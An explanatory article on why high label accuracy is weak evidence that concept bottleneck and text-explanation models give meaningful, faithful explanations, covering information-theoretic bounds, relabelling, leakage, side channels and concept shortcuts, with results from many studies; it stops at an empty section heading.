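# Whether accuracy can validate explanations in concept bottleneck and text-explanation models

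## What are concept bottleneck and text-explanation models?

Concept bottleneck models and text-explanation models are classifiers that produce a human-readable intermediate output and predict a label from it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores the input against a list of named concepts, while a text-explanation model generates a passage of ordinary language about it. Explanations of neural networks usually come after training, but in these models the readable step is part of the prediction, and their designers often offer high accuracy as evidence that the step is meaningful. Most of the work concerns image classification and often uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, a collection of photographs covering 200 bird species.

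One of those photographs shows a yellow-bellied flycatcher on a wire fence. In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024) ran it through both a CBM and a text-explanation model. The CBM's three highest-scoring concepts were "olive-colored sides" (0.77), "green head" (0.55) and "a small, green body" (0.52). The last part of the model, the label predictor, turns such scores into a species. The text-explanation model produced a sentence about a small green and yellow bird perched on a wire fence with leaves to the side, and its label predictor took that sentence as input. A reader who doubts either model's answer can check the concepts or the sentence against the photograph, but it is harder to tell whether the green head or the yellow plumage really led to the predicted species.

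### How a concept bottleneck model works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its name and modern form, but traces the idea to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals. Let $x$ be the input, $c$ the true values of $k$ concepts and $y$ the true label. A concept predictor $g$ maps $x$ to $k$ scores, and a label predictor $f$ maps the scores to a label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. The input can affect the prediction only through the scores. Task accuracy compares $f(g(x))$ with $y$, and concept accuracy compares $g(x)$ with $c$. Users can also intervene on the scores. For example, a radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite the bone spur score and see how this affects the predicted severity of the arthritis.

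Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts, so $f$ meets the imperfect scores of $g$ only at test time. In sequential training $g$ comes first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ actually produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

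where $i$ runs over training examples and $j$ over concepts, $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. As $\lambda$ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

The choice of training method matters because only joint training lets the label loss reshape the concepts. On the bird dataset, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, Koh and colleagues reported error rates of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for a standard network. Joint training closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the other bottleneck models and the standard network. It did so without raising the average concept error, which was 3.1% in the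 joint model and 3.4% in the other two. That low concept error is less impressive than it looks, because the concepts describe the species and only indirectly the individual photograph. The original annotations were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote and gave every training bird of a species the same attributes.

A concept score can also be hard or soft. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025), a hard score lies in $\{0,1\}$ and a soft score anywhere in $[0,1]$. A hard score for "yellow belly" is a yes or a no, while a soft score might be 0.62 for one bird and 0.71 for the next. Those differences leave more room for leakage, which is information that helps to predict the label but isn't part of the concept's meaning. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues used logits, the unbounded numbers that a network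 computes before converting them into probabilities. When the researchers passed probabilities to the label predictor instead, the joint model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the conversion makes optimisation harder.

### Dispensing with human annotation

The 2020 design requires a label for every concept on every training image, and few datasets have such labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this requirement by starting with an already trained network. They keep its weights fixed and represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal vector space. To find the direction for "stripes", they take 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, which may come from another dataset, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The concept score of a new image is the length of its projection onto that direction,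 and a sparse linear model or a decision tree uses the scores to predict a label.

Where even those examples are lacking, CLIP can supply the direction. CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one vector space, so that a picture of a striped animal lands near the word "stripes". Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the score of an image $x$ on a concept $t$ as

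$$\frac{E_{\text{text}}(t)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where the two $E$s are the text and image encoders of CLIP or a similar model. The numerator starts from the similarity between word and picture, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the training data, put it on a common scale.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew their list of concepts from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts, such as that a cat has whiskers and a truck has a bumper. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and its broader categories. They filtered out long, redundant and poorly matched answers, then trained a new layer on top of the existing network. Each unit in this layer is trained to match how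 CLIP's score for one concept varies across the training images, and the researchers discard units that don't match closely enough. A sparse linear label predictor then uses the remaining units to predict the class, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

No person in this procedure labels whether a given bird has olive sides. The procedure uses CLIP's similarity score as the label, errors included, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues considered CLIP less reliable on specialist terms such as the "blue whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in melanoma. A more recent design, *AnyBottle* (2026), doesn't need a language model's list of concepts either. It can draw its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activations into many rarely active features. In each round, it takes the cases where the bottleneck's predictions differ from those of a black-box teacher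 and adds the one concept that best accounts for the bottleneck's remaining failures among them.

Some designs also relax the bottleneck by adding a side channel, a path by which information about the input reaches the label without passing through the explanation. When the concept list was too limited for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second predictor that works directly from the network's internal representation of the image, and summed the two outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. They report that the extra predictor contributes only where the concepts alone give the wrong answer. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody can cleanly intervene on one concept when a side channel may carry the same information.

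### Text in place of a list

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes predict-then-explain language models, which produce an answer and then write a rationale for it, from explain-then-predict models, which write an explanation and then infer the label from it. Self-rationalising models generate both within one shared framework. Only explain-then-predict models make the text a bottleneck, so "text-explanation model" here refers only to them.

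A strict text-explanation model gives the label predictor only the text. In *Reading Is Believing*, Udo and Koshinaka (2024) connected an off-the-shelf image captioner to BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned to classify photographs of disasters from the captions. For a picture of a stormy sea, one captioner described an oil rig on a foggy day, and the classifier answered "not disaster". Another captioner described a large wave crashing over the ocean, and the classifier correctly answered "hurricane". The mistake is easy to trace because the first caption doesn't mention the waves. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) used the same design with up to five captions per image. They replaced class names and group names in the captions with a neutral phrase such as "the object" before classification, then averaged the predictions.

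The main form of Yamaguchi and Nishida's explanation bottleneck model (XBM), which produced the flycatcher sentence, gives its label predictor both the sentence and a numerical representation of the image, so the prediction does not have to depend on the sentence alone. This design comes from the side channel of the post-hoc CBM. Yamaguchi and Nishida also tested a text-only variant on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. With a modest captioner, accuracy was 67.8% with text and image but 18.3% with text alone. With a much larger vision-language model as the captioner, accuracy was 74.4% and 73.7%, respectively. The 67.8% is therefore very little evidence of how much useful information the sentences contained, whereas the larger model's sentences evidently contained nearly everything its label predictor needed.

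### Plausible, faithful, informative, degenerate

Four words describe the quality of an explanation, and one can apply without the others. The first two have had settled meanings since Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers were conflating them.

A *plausible* explanation is one that a person finds convincing. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports a model that wrote fluent, well-formed explanations of computer code, except that they described an unrelated algorithm. Anyone who did not check the code would have found nothing wrong. (Part of the fault lay in the experiment's design, since the training data deliberately paired code with mismatched explanations.)

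A *faithful* explanation correctly reports what the prediction depended on. Suppose a CBM grades a knee as severely arthritic and shows a high score for a narrow joint space. If the grade drops when someone sets that score to normal, there is good reason to think the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and they warn that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a judge who reads one alongside a prediction of reoffending will believe it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some authors also call an output faithful when it agrees with the input. A caption that matches its photograph is faithful in this second sense even if it had no influence on the label.

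An *informative* explanation gives the reader relevant details about the case beyond the label. If a model answers "yellow-bellied flycatcher", the explanation "It is a yellow-bellied flycatcher" does not show why, even if it is faithful, while "small, green and yellow" gives the reader something to look for. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues delete any concept whose wording is too close to a class name, and Cagliyan and colleagues censor captions.

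A *degenerate* explanation has lost its ordinary meaning. When Yamaguchi and Nishida removed the training penalty that keeps the XBM's language close to normal captions, its explanation for the flycatcher became a row of 2s, and its explanation for a lynx became the word "when" repeated.

### How accuracy became the headline

The early concept models of 2009 were less accurate than ordinary neural networks, and Koh and colleagues wrote that this left a perception that interpretability and accuracy trade off against each other, which their paper set out to dispel. They called competitive accuracy "necessary for bottleneck models to be viable in practice", but said the design's real strength was interpretation and intervention. Later papers continued to emphasize accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wrote that a shortfall in accuracy reduces the incentive to deploy concept bottleneck models,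 and Oikarinen and colleagues called it a barrier to adoption. Tan et al. (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, still listed lower accuracy as a failing of the post-hoc and label-free designs. Reporting accuracy is a sensible way to show an engineer how much performance is lost by adding the bottleneck.

On the bird photographs the answer has been oddly stable:

| Source | What the label predictor receives | Accuracy | Unrestricted network in the same paper |
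|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, joint training | concept scores | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, no side channel | concept scores | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | concept scores | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| Yamaguchi and Nishida | text and image | 81.0% | 83.5% |

Accuracy drops by about two and a half points each time, although the models differ in almost everything else, including whether a person ever checked a concept. The agreement is probably partly luck, since other drops were larger. On CIFAR-100, the post-hoc model without its side channel lost 18 points, and independent training in the 2020 paper lost more than six on the birds. Absolute accuracies are also hard to compare across papers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues describe the same underlying bird network, but report its accuracy as 61.2% and 76.7%, respectively.

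The lack of concept annotations in later work probably strengthened the habit of comparing models by label accuracy. Koh and colleagues could report concept accuracy alongside task accuracy because they had true concept values. Label-free CBMs have no such values on most datasets, and text-explanation models usually have no reference explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a user study instead, and Yamaguchi and Nishida measured how fluent each sentence was and how well it matched its image. But every classification dataset comes with labels, so label accuracy is the only result available for all of these designs. In 2026 Cagliyan and colleagues still used it to compare CBMs, the XBM and their own text-only model, with the caveat that differences in visual networks and in access to the image limit the comparison.

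Udo and Koshinaka relied on accuracy more than most in arguing for text bottlenecks. Their best text-only system identified disaster types correctly 85.1% of the time, against 84.2% for the best image classifier they tried. The text in that system came from CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes prompts for image generators by combining phrases from a stock of about 100,000. They say its output is not meant for human readers, and it often included irrelevant phrases such as "movie poster". Accuracy was 78.1% with the best ordinary captioner, whose sentences a person could use.

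## What does high accuracy prove about an explanation?

As Udo and Koshinaka's results suggest, high accuracy does not guarantee an explanation that a person could use. It must prove something, though, because their classifier had only the text to go on. The argument from accuracy to meaning usually goes unstated, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The label predictor receives no information about the input except the explanation.
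2. It predicts the labels of new inputs well.
3. Therefore the explanation contains information about the label.
4. Therefore the explanation is meaningful.

"Meaningful" here means that the words carry the information in their ordinary sense, so that a high score for "yellow belly" indicates a yellow belly to the label predictor. The first two statements establish that the explanation contains information, but not that it is meaningful. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that judging these models mainly by accuracy hides whether their concepts are meaningful or merely predictive.

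### How much information accuracy guarantees

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns an accuracy into a minimum amount of information. Let $Y$ be the label and $E$ the explanation. The information that $E$ carries about $Y$, written $I(Y;E)$, is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the explanation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For $K$ equally frequent classes and an error rate of $p$,

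$$I(Y;E)\;\ge\;\log_2 K-H(p)-p\,\log_2(K-1).$$

With 200 bird species and 80% accuracy, about what Koh and colleagues reached with joint training, this gives

$$\log_2 200-H(0.2)-0.2\,\log_2 199\;\approx\;7.64-0.72-1.53\;\approx\;5.4\ \text{bits}.$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the species before the model answers. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and picking out one species from 200 takes 7.64 bits. The other two terms add up to the most uncertainty that can remain after the model answers. Part of this is uncertainty about whether the answer is right, which for a model that is wrong one time in five is $H(0.2)=-0.2\log_2 0.2-0.8\log_2 0.8$, or 0.72 bits. The rest is uncertainty about the true species when the answer is wrong. It could be any of the other 199, which leaves at most 7.64 bits in a fifth of cases, or 1.53 bits on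 average. Because the label predictor computes its answer from the explanation alone, the explanation must contain at least as much information about the species as the answer does.

The 5.4 bits are a minimum. At chance accuracy (0.5% for 200 species), the minimum would be zero. The calculation measures how well the explanations distinguish the species, and it would give the same result whatever language they were in.

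### The relabelling argument

Suppose a text-explanation model classifies three kinds of bird, and its descriptions are good ones. Now replace each description with a nonsense word and adjust the label predictor to match:

| Original explanation | Recoded explanation | Label in both models |
|---|---|---|
| "red with a crest" | "dax" | cardinal |
| "black all over" | "mib" | crow |
| "yellow with black wings" | "tove" | goldfinch |

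The second model gives the same answer as the first on every photograph. Even the mistakes carry over: if the first model describes a cardinal in poor light as "black all over" and answers "crow", the second writes "mib" and also answers "crow". In general, let $g$ produce the explanation, let $f$ predict the label from it, and let $r$ be any one-to-one recoding of the explanations. The recoded model produces $r(g(x))$, and its label predictor first undoes the recoding:

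$$f\big(r^{-1}(r(g(x)))\big)=f(g(x)).$$

Accuracy is unchanged, and so is $I(Y;E)$. Measuring the information directly instead of inferring it from accuracy would therefore not expose the nonsense.

The recoding can also use real words. A model could describe every cardinal as "black all over", every crow as "yellow with black wings" and every goldfinch as "red with a crest". Its accuracy would again be the same, but a reader would see fluent English and might believe the descriptions.

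Recoding a model's concepts arguably loses nothing, since anyone with the codebook can translate them back. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's concepts as correct if they match the true ones after reordering the list and recoding each concept separately, provided that the label predictor undoes those changes. This standard is reasonable for a researcher with enough annotated examples to work out which learned concept is which, but a user who sees only "dax" cannot translate it. Translation also fails when a model merges concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that no renaming can separate two digits that a model has learned to report as the same number.

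The relabelling argument doesn't imply that training will produce nonsense. Koh and colleagues' joint training includes a separate penalty for wrong concept values, which would be large for a recoded model. But when a model trains on labels alone, "dax" and "red with a crest" receive the same reward.

### How little room a label needs

A code for the species also takes very little space. Eight yes-or-no concepts have $2^8=256$ possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 species its own. Seven concepts have only 128 patterns, so a model could classify at most 128 species correctly, and its accuracy could not exceed 64%. A single token, the unit in which language models write, is more than enough to encode the species, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 250 for each one.

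A linear label predictor is also enough to decode the eight concepts. It can give each species a point for every concept that agrees with its pattern and subtract a point for every one that disagrees, so only the species with the matching pattern scores eight. An engineer who inspected the weights would find a clear list of concepts for and against each species, even if the concept names had nothing to do with the patterns.

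Many real models have an even wider bottleneck. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that sorts sheep into three levels of pain from eight scores describing the face. Choosing among three levels takes at most 1.6 bits, less than eight scores can carry. The model was right 80.4% of the time, but the paper says that agreement on pain cannot show whether the model learned the concepts, and the paper checks those separately against annotations of the face.

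In the bird dataset, all training photographs of a species share the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that each species has its own combination of values. A model that recognises the species some other way can therefore get every concept right without examining the bird's belly or wings. Their results suggest that this happens. The species-level values agree with what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet a jointly trained CBM matched the species-level values 94.8% of the time. Some of the gap may be annotator error, since only one person labelled each photograph. But many of the mismatches involve features that aren't visible in the photograph, which a model can only infer from what is typical of the species. High accuracy on these concept labels,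 like high accuracy on the species, therefore doesn't show that the model detected the concepts in the photograph.

### When information can go around the explanation

When the label predictor also receives a side channel $S$, Fano's inequality applies to $E$ and $S$ together. An accuracy of 80% then guarantees that they jointly carry at least 5.4 bits about the label, but the explanation's share could be zero, so even the valid part of the argument fails. The XBM had access to the image when it reached 81.0% on the birds, so that accuracy guarantees nothing about its sentences.

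*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives a minimal example in which a linear label predictor receives a list of concepts and a side channel, one extra number that encodes the class. The model can predict perfectly while ignoring every concept. In experiments, Debot and Marra replaced the side channel with a value that did not depend on the input and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on the side channel, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits. In that task, the concepts (the digits) fully determine the answer, and some of the label predictors were flexible enough to learn addition.

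Side channels are not always obvious from a model's description. A concept embedding model shows the user one score per concept but passes learned vectors to its label predictor. Saralajew and colleagues trained such a model on the individual bird annotations and measured an accuracy of 67.5%. A new linear predictor that received only the scores reached 52.2%. By Fano's inequality, these accuracies guarantee 4.3 bits of information about the label in the vectors, but only 3.0 bits in the scores. Retraining a label predictor on the explanation alone therefore shows how much label information the explanation is guaranteed to contain, though it still doesn't show what the scores mean.

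### Why true explanations can predict badly

Low accuracy is also weak evidence against an explanation. In an example from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If the three are equally common, a label predictor given only this concept will be right a third of the time, even if "It is a top" is a true description of the garment.

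Saralajew and colleagues trained three types of classifier on the annotators' records for each bird photograph, without the photograph itself. The best identified the species 37.5% of the time, which is far above chance but less than half the accuracy of the 2020 joint model. A CBM that reported exactly what the annotators recorded would therefore look like a failure if judged by accuracy. The researchers don't treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling, because the records contain errors and a yes-or-no entry leaves out differences of degree that a model could legitimately use.

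High accuracy can even count against an explanation. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts, with an exception for side channels. Any accuracy above that level must come from information that the concepts don't express. If 37.5% were the best possible accuracy on the birds, more than half of an 80% accuracy would count as leakage. That estimate is too high because the records are noisy, but high accuracy is still more suspicious when the true concepts reveal less about the label.

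Makonnen and colleagues express the same idea in terms of information. If $C$ stands for the true concept values, leakage is $I(Y;E\mid C)$, the information that the explanation $E$ adds about the label $Y$ for someone who already knows $C$. They observe that CBMs implicitly assume the concepts are sufficient, meaning that the input adds nothing about the label once the concepts are known. Where this holds, poor accuracy indicates a fault in the concept scores or the label predictor. But leakage is then zero by definition, even for a model that has relabelled all its concepts, so a leakage test cannot detect the relabelling.

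### When accuracy is better evidence

Relabelling works only if the label predictor can learn the code. Some label predictors never train with the explainer and interpret words in their ordinary sense, such as a person who knows birds or a rule that an engineer wrote by hand. They can't get from "dax" to "cardinal", and "black all over" will lead them to the wrong bird. Schmalwasser and colleagues accordingly limit their criticism of accuracy to label predictors that are optimised rather than fixed. They show that, under certain assumptions, an optimised predictor can recover the network's original activations even from random concepts.

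Some existing designs partly prevent hidden codes in explanations. In Koh and colleagues' independent training, the two parts learn separately and so cannot develop a private code together. Its 76.0% accuracy on the birds is therefore better evidence for the explanations than the 80.1% from joint training. But both parts learned from the species-level values, which already encode the species. Udo and Koshinaka's captioners never trained on the disaster labels, so training did not reward them for hiding the labels in the text. Their classifier did train on the captions, however, and could exploit any pattern in them, including an irrelevant phrase that happened to appear more often with one kind of disaster.

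Even when the rule that turns concepts into decisions is fixed, a model can be accurate while using the wrong concepts. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a self-driving car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A model that reports pedestrians as red lights will still stop at all the right moments. The rule uses "red light" in its ordinary sense, but it requires the car to stop in either case, so accuracy can't reveal the confusion. The error becomes dangerous if a new rule lets the car pass red lights in an emergency as long as nobody is in the road, because the car may then treat a pedestrian as a red light and keep going.

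How much a fixed rule helps depends on the task. Bortolotti and colleagues tested a system that was given the correct rule and had to learn to recognise handwritten digits from the final answers alone. When the task was to add two digits, the system scored 0.98 out of 1 on the sums and 0.99 on the digits. When it only had to say whether the sum was odd or even, it scored 0.99 on the answers but 0.43 on the digits. A comparable system that also had to learn the rule scored 0.99 on the answers and 0.07 on the digits, even after the researchers had matched its concepts to the true ones as well as they could.

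The difference is how many wrong readings fit the answers. A model that only has to say whether the sum of the digits is odd can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still always be right. Fewer wrong readings fit if the model has to give the sum itself. A single sum may still be ambiguous, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that nine different pairs of digits add up to 10. But only two zeros add up to 0, which identifies the zeros, and a zero paired with any other digit then reveals that digit. With enough examples, and with the same recogniser applied to each digit separately, only the correct reading fits all the sums. Accuracy is therefore good evidence here, but few tasks are so tightly constrained, and nobody has shown that naming a bird from its colours is one of them.

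With text explanations, an ordinary reader will also score perfectly if the explanation names the class, as in "It is a yellow-bellied flycatcher". Removing class names prevents this, but a model could still recognise the flycatcher by its head and then describe how such birds usually look, rather than what the image shows. Its description would mention yellow even if a leaf hid the belly, and a birdwatcher reading it would still name the right species.

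## How do concept scores carry information their names do not mention?

When a CBM trains on concept labels, a complete recoding such as "dax" for "red with a crest" is unlikely, but concept scores commonly carry extra information in a less obvious way. A score counts as an accurate concept prediction if it is on the correct side of 0.5, so its exact value can encode something else that the label predictor uses.

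### How the label loss changes a score

Suppose a CBM has one concept, "yellow belly", and must distinguish goldfinches from yellow warblers, both of which have yellow bellies. The true value of the concept is 1 for every bird, so a label predictor that received only the true value would have to guess. If the two species are equally common, guessing gives a cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ per bird.

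With joint training, the model can do better. If the concept predictor gives goldfinches about 0.97 and warblers about 0.83, the label predictor can put a cut-off at 0.90 and separate them. Training finds such solutions because the error signal from the label passes back through the label predictor into the concept predictor, and it keeps lowering the warblers' scores as long as this reduces label errors. The concept loss pushes the scores back towards 1, but the push may be weak. Lowering a score from 0.97 to 0.83 increases the concept loss by

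$$-\ln 0.83-(-\ln 0.97)\approx 0.186-0.030=0.156,$$

which the training objective then multiplies by $\lambda$. For the bird dataset, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the 2020 paper's value, $\lambda=0.01$. At that setting the distortion costs less than 0.002 per bird, while the label loss can fall by almost 0.69. Even at $\lambda=1$ the distortion would be worthwhile.

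A user who sees 0.83 will probably read it as an 83% chance of a yellow belly, but the label predictor uses it as a code for "warbler". Concept accuracy is still 100% because every score is above 0.5.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in trained models with two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a label that is 1 if at least one of them is present. When $c_1$ is absent, the label depends on $c_2$, so knowing the true value of $c_1$ removes only 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label if all four combinations are equally common. A score for $c_1$ can remove more if it also varies with $c_2$.

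The researchers plotted the scores for $c_1$ in three models. In the hard model, they trained the concept predictor without the label and gave the label predictor only zeros and ones. Before rounding, the concept predictor's scores gathered near 0 and 1, like the true values, except for a cluster near 0.5 for inputs where its prediction was uncertain. In a jointly trained soft model with $\lambda=1$, the scores split into further groups according to $c_2$ and the label. With $\lambda=0.01$, the score for $c_1$ strongly predicted both $c_2$ and the label, and its distribution resembled the label's more than the concept's. The hard model and the $\lambda=1$ model had nearly the same concept accuracy.

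When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, the hard model's label accuracy rose with each correction. The models with more leakage responded worse because correcting a score can remove information about the label. For example, when $c_1$ is absent and $c_2$ is present, a leaky score for $c_1$ helps to signal that the label is 1, and correcting the score to 0 removes that signal.

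Leakage tends to be worse when the concepts leave out something the task needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record, so the model may encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. When the researchers removed concepts from five datasets, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

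An overly simple label predictor can have the same effect. A linear predictor only adds up evidence from separate concepts, so if two concepts together mean something that neither means alone, the scores have to carry that information. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons when the task was too complex for a linear predictor. This is a problem for designers, who often choose linear predictors because people can read their weights.

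### The studies of 2021

Margeloiu and colleagues were among the first to test for leakage, using knee X-rays and ten clinical concepts. They trained models with only one concept at a time and measured the error in the predicted arthritis grade. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the same concept's true value.

| What the label predictor used | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
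|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept did almost as well as one with all ten. When that one concept was the tenth, the model's error was 0.44, whereas predicting from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80. The score must therefore have carried a good deal of information about the knee beyond the concept it was named for. The other two training methods gave results much closer to those from the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to get the promised benefits of CBMs.

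Concept scores leak information under sequential training too, even though the concept predictor never sees the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image. Accuracy should then have been 50%, but a sequentially trained model reached 69%.

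The extra information came from the network's degree of confidence that a concept was absent. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for that concept, so the scores preserve some information about where images lie relative to one another. The score for "four" correlated at −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

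*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four groups of points. A line separates the points where a concept is present from those where it is absent, and each side has one group near the line and one farther away. The label is 1 for the far group where the concept is present and the near group where it is absent, and 0 for the other two. Knowing only whether the concept is present therefore doesn't help predict the label. But the four groups might get scores of about 0.02, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.98, which are enough to identify the label. In the paper's experiment, soft scores gave 85.6% accuracy and rounded scores gave 49.5%.

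In another artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the true concepts predicted the label 74.5% of the time, while a label predictor trained on the concept scores was right 95.9% of the time. When they compressed the same scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. Neither the concepts nor the task had changed, so they concluded that the accuracy partly measured how much of the input's layout the concept predictor had preserved.

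They also tested two ways of keeping other information out of the named scores. To test the first, adding an unnamed score to capture the missing information, they defined the label as 1 when at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and named only two of the quantities as concepts. With the true values of those two, the best possible accuracy is 75%, because they disagree half the time and the label then depends on the third. A jointly trained model with only the two named scores exceeded 90%. Adding the unnamed score did not solve the problem. What it represented varied from run to run, and both named scores still carried information about the third quantity.

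The other method, concept whitening, aligns directions inside a network with named concepts and removes the correlations between them. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from directions assigned to other concepts. Removing correlations rules out only linear relationships, and a concept's full internal representation contains more information than the single summary value that users see.

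### When one concept stands in for another

A score can also go wrong before any label is involved, if the concept predictor detects one thing by looking at another. Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour". This happened with both independent and joint training, so training the concept predictor without the label loss did not prevent it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) later found that the bird's eye was a common source of evidence for concepts unrelated to eyes. Occasionally a map highlighted the right part, such as the bill for "dagger-shaped bill", but maps for other concepts in the same image highlighted that part too.

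Saliency maps are unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might not suit CBMs. Editing the image is a more direct test. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and their models still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. Two of the three predictions stayed the same when the whole head was removed. The models had presumably learned to infer the bill's features from the bird's body.

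Heidemann and colleagues trained concept predictors without a label predictor, so leakage from the label cannot explain the result. They attribute it to some concepts nearly always occurring together. To test this, they generated scenes of three-dimensional shapes in which a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) either both appeared or were both absent. On new scenes where the two shapes varied independently, the model recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy but the icosphere with only 43.1%, which is worse than guessing. The model had learned to detect the torus, the easier shape, and used it to predict the icosphere as well.

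Ordinary concept accuracy does not detect this, because the test images usually contain the same correlations as the training images. In a milder version of the experiment, with a correlation of 0.89 and half the training data, the model seemed to have learned the icosphere well when measured on the standard test set. Like label accuracy, concept accuracy can be high even when the model gets the right answers for the wrong reason.

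*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that fully determines it. A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect its score. A model that detects "red fruit" from the presence of a fruit bowl does not respect locality. The paper reports that many concept-based models in use also fail to do so, including some trained on data without any shortcut to exploit. It treats this fault as separate from leakage, and the two can occur separately. For example, a model might predict "yellow belly" from the bird's head, but if it outputs a hard score, that score could convey only a yes or no.

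Varied training data can reduce these failures. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that CBMs used distinct and mostly sensible regions for different concepts when the concepts did not always occur together in training. Its datasets included playing cards and chest X-rays. When the X-rays had concept labels assigned by class, the saliency maps for all concepts became nearly identical. Some maps also missed the regions marked as correct, so varied data does not guarantee the right result. The finding suggests that the bird dataset, which labels concepts by species, is particularly unsuitable for learning concepts.

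Giving more weight to examples that contain one concept without the other also helps, if the data include any. When the correlation between the torus and the icosphere was 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%.

### Repairs and their costs

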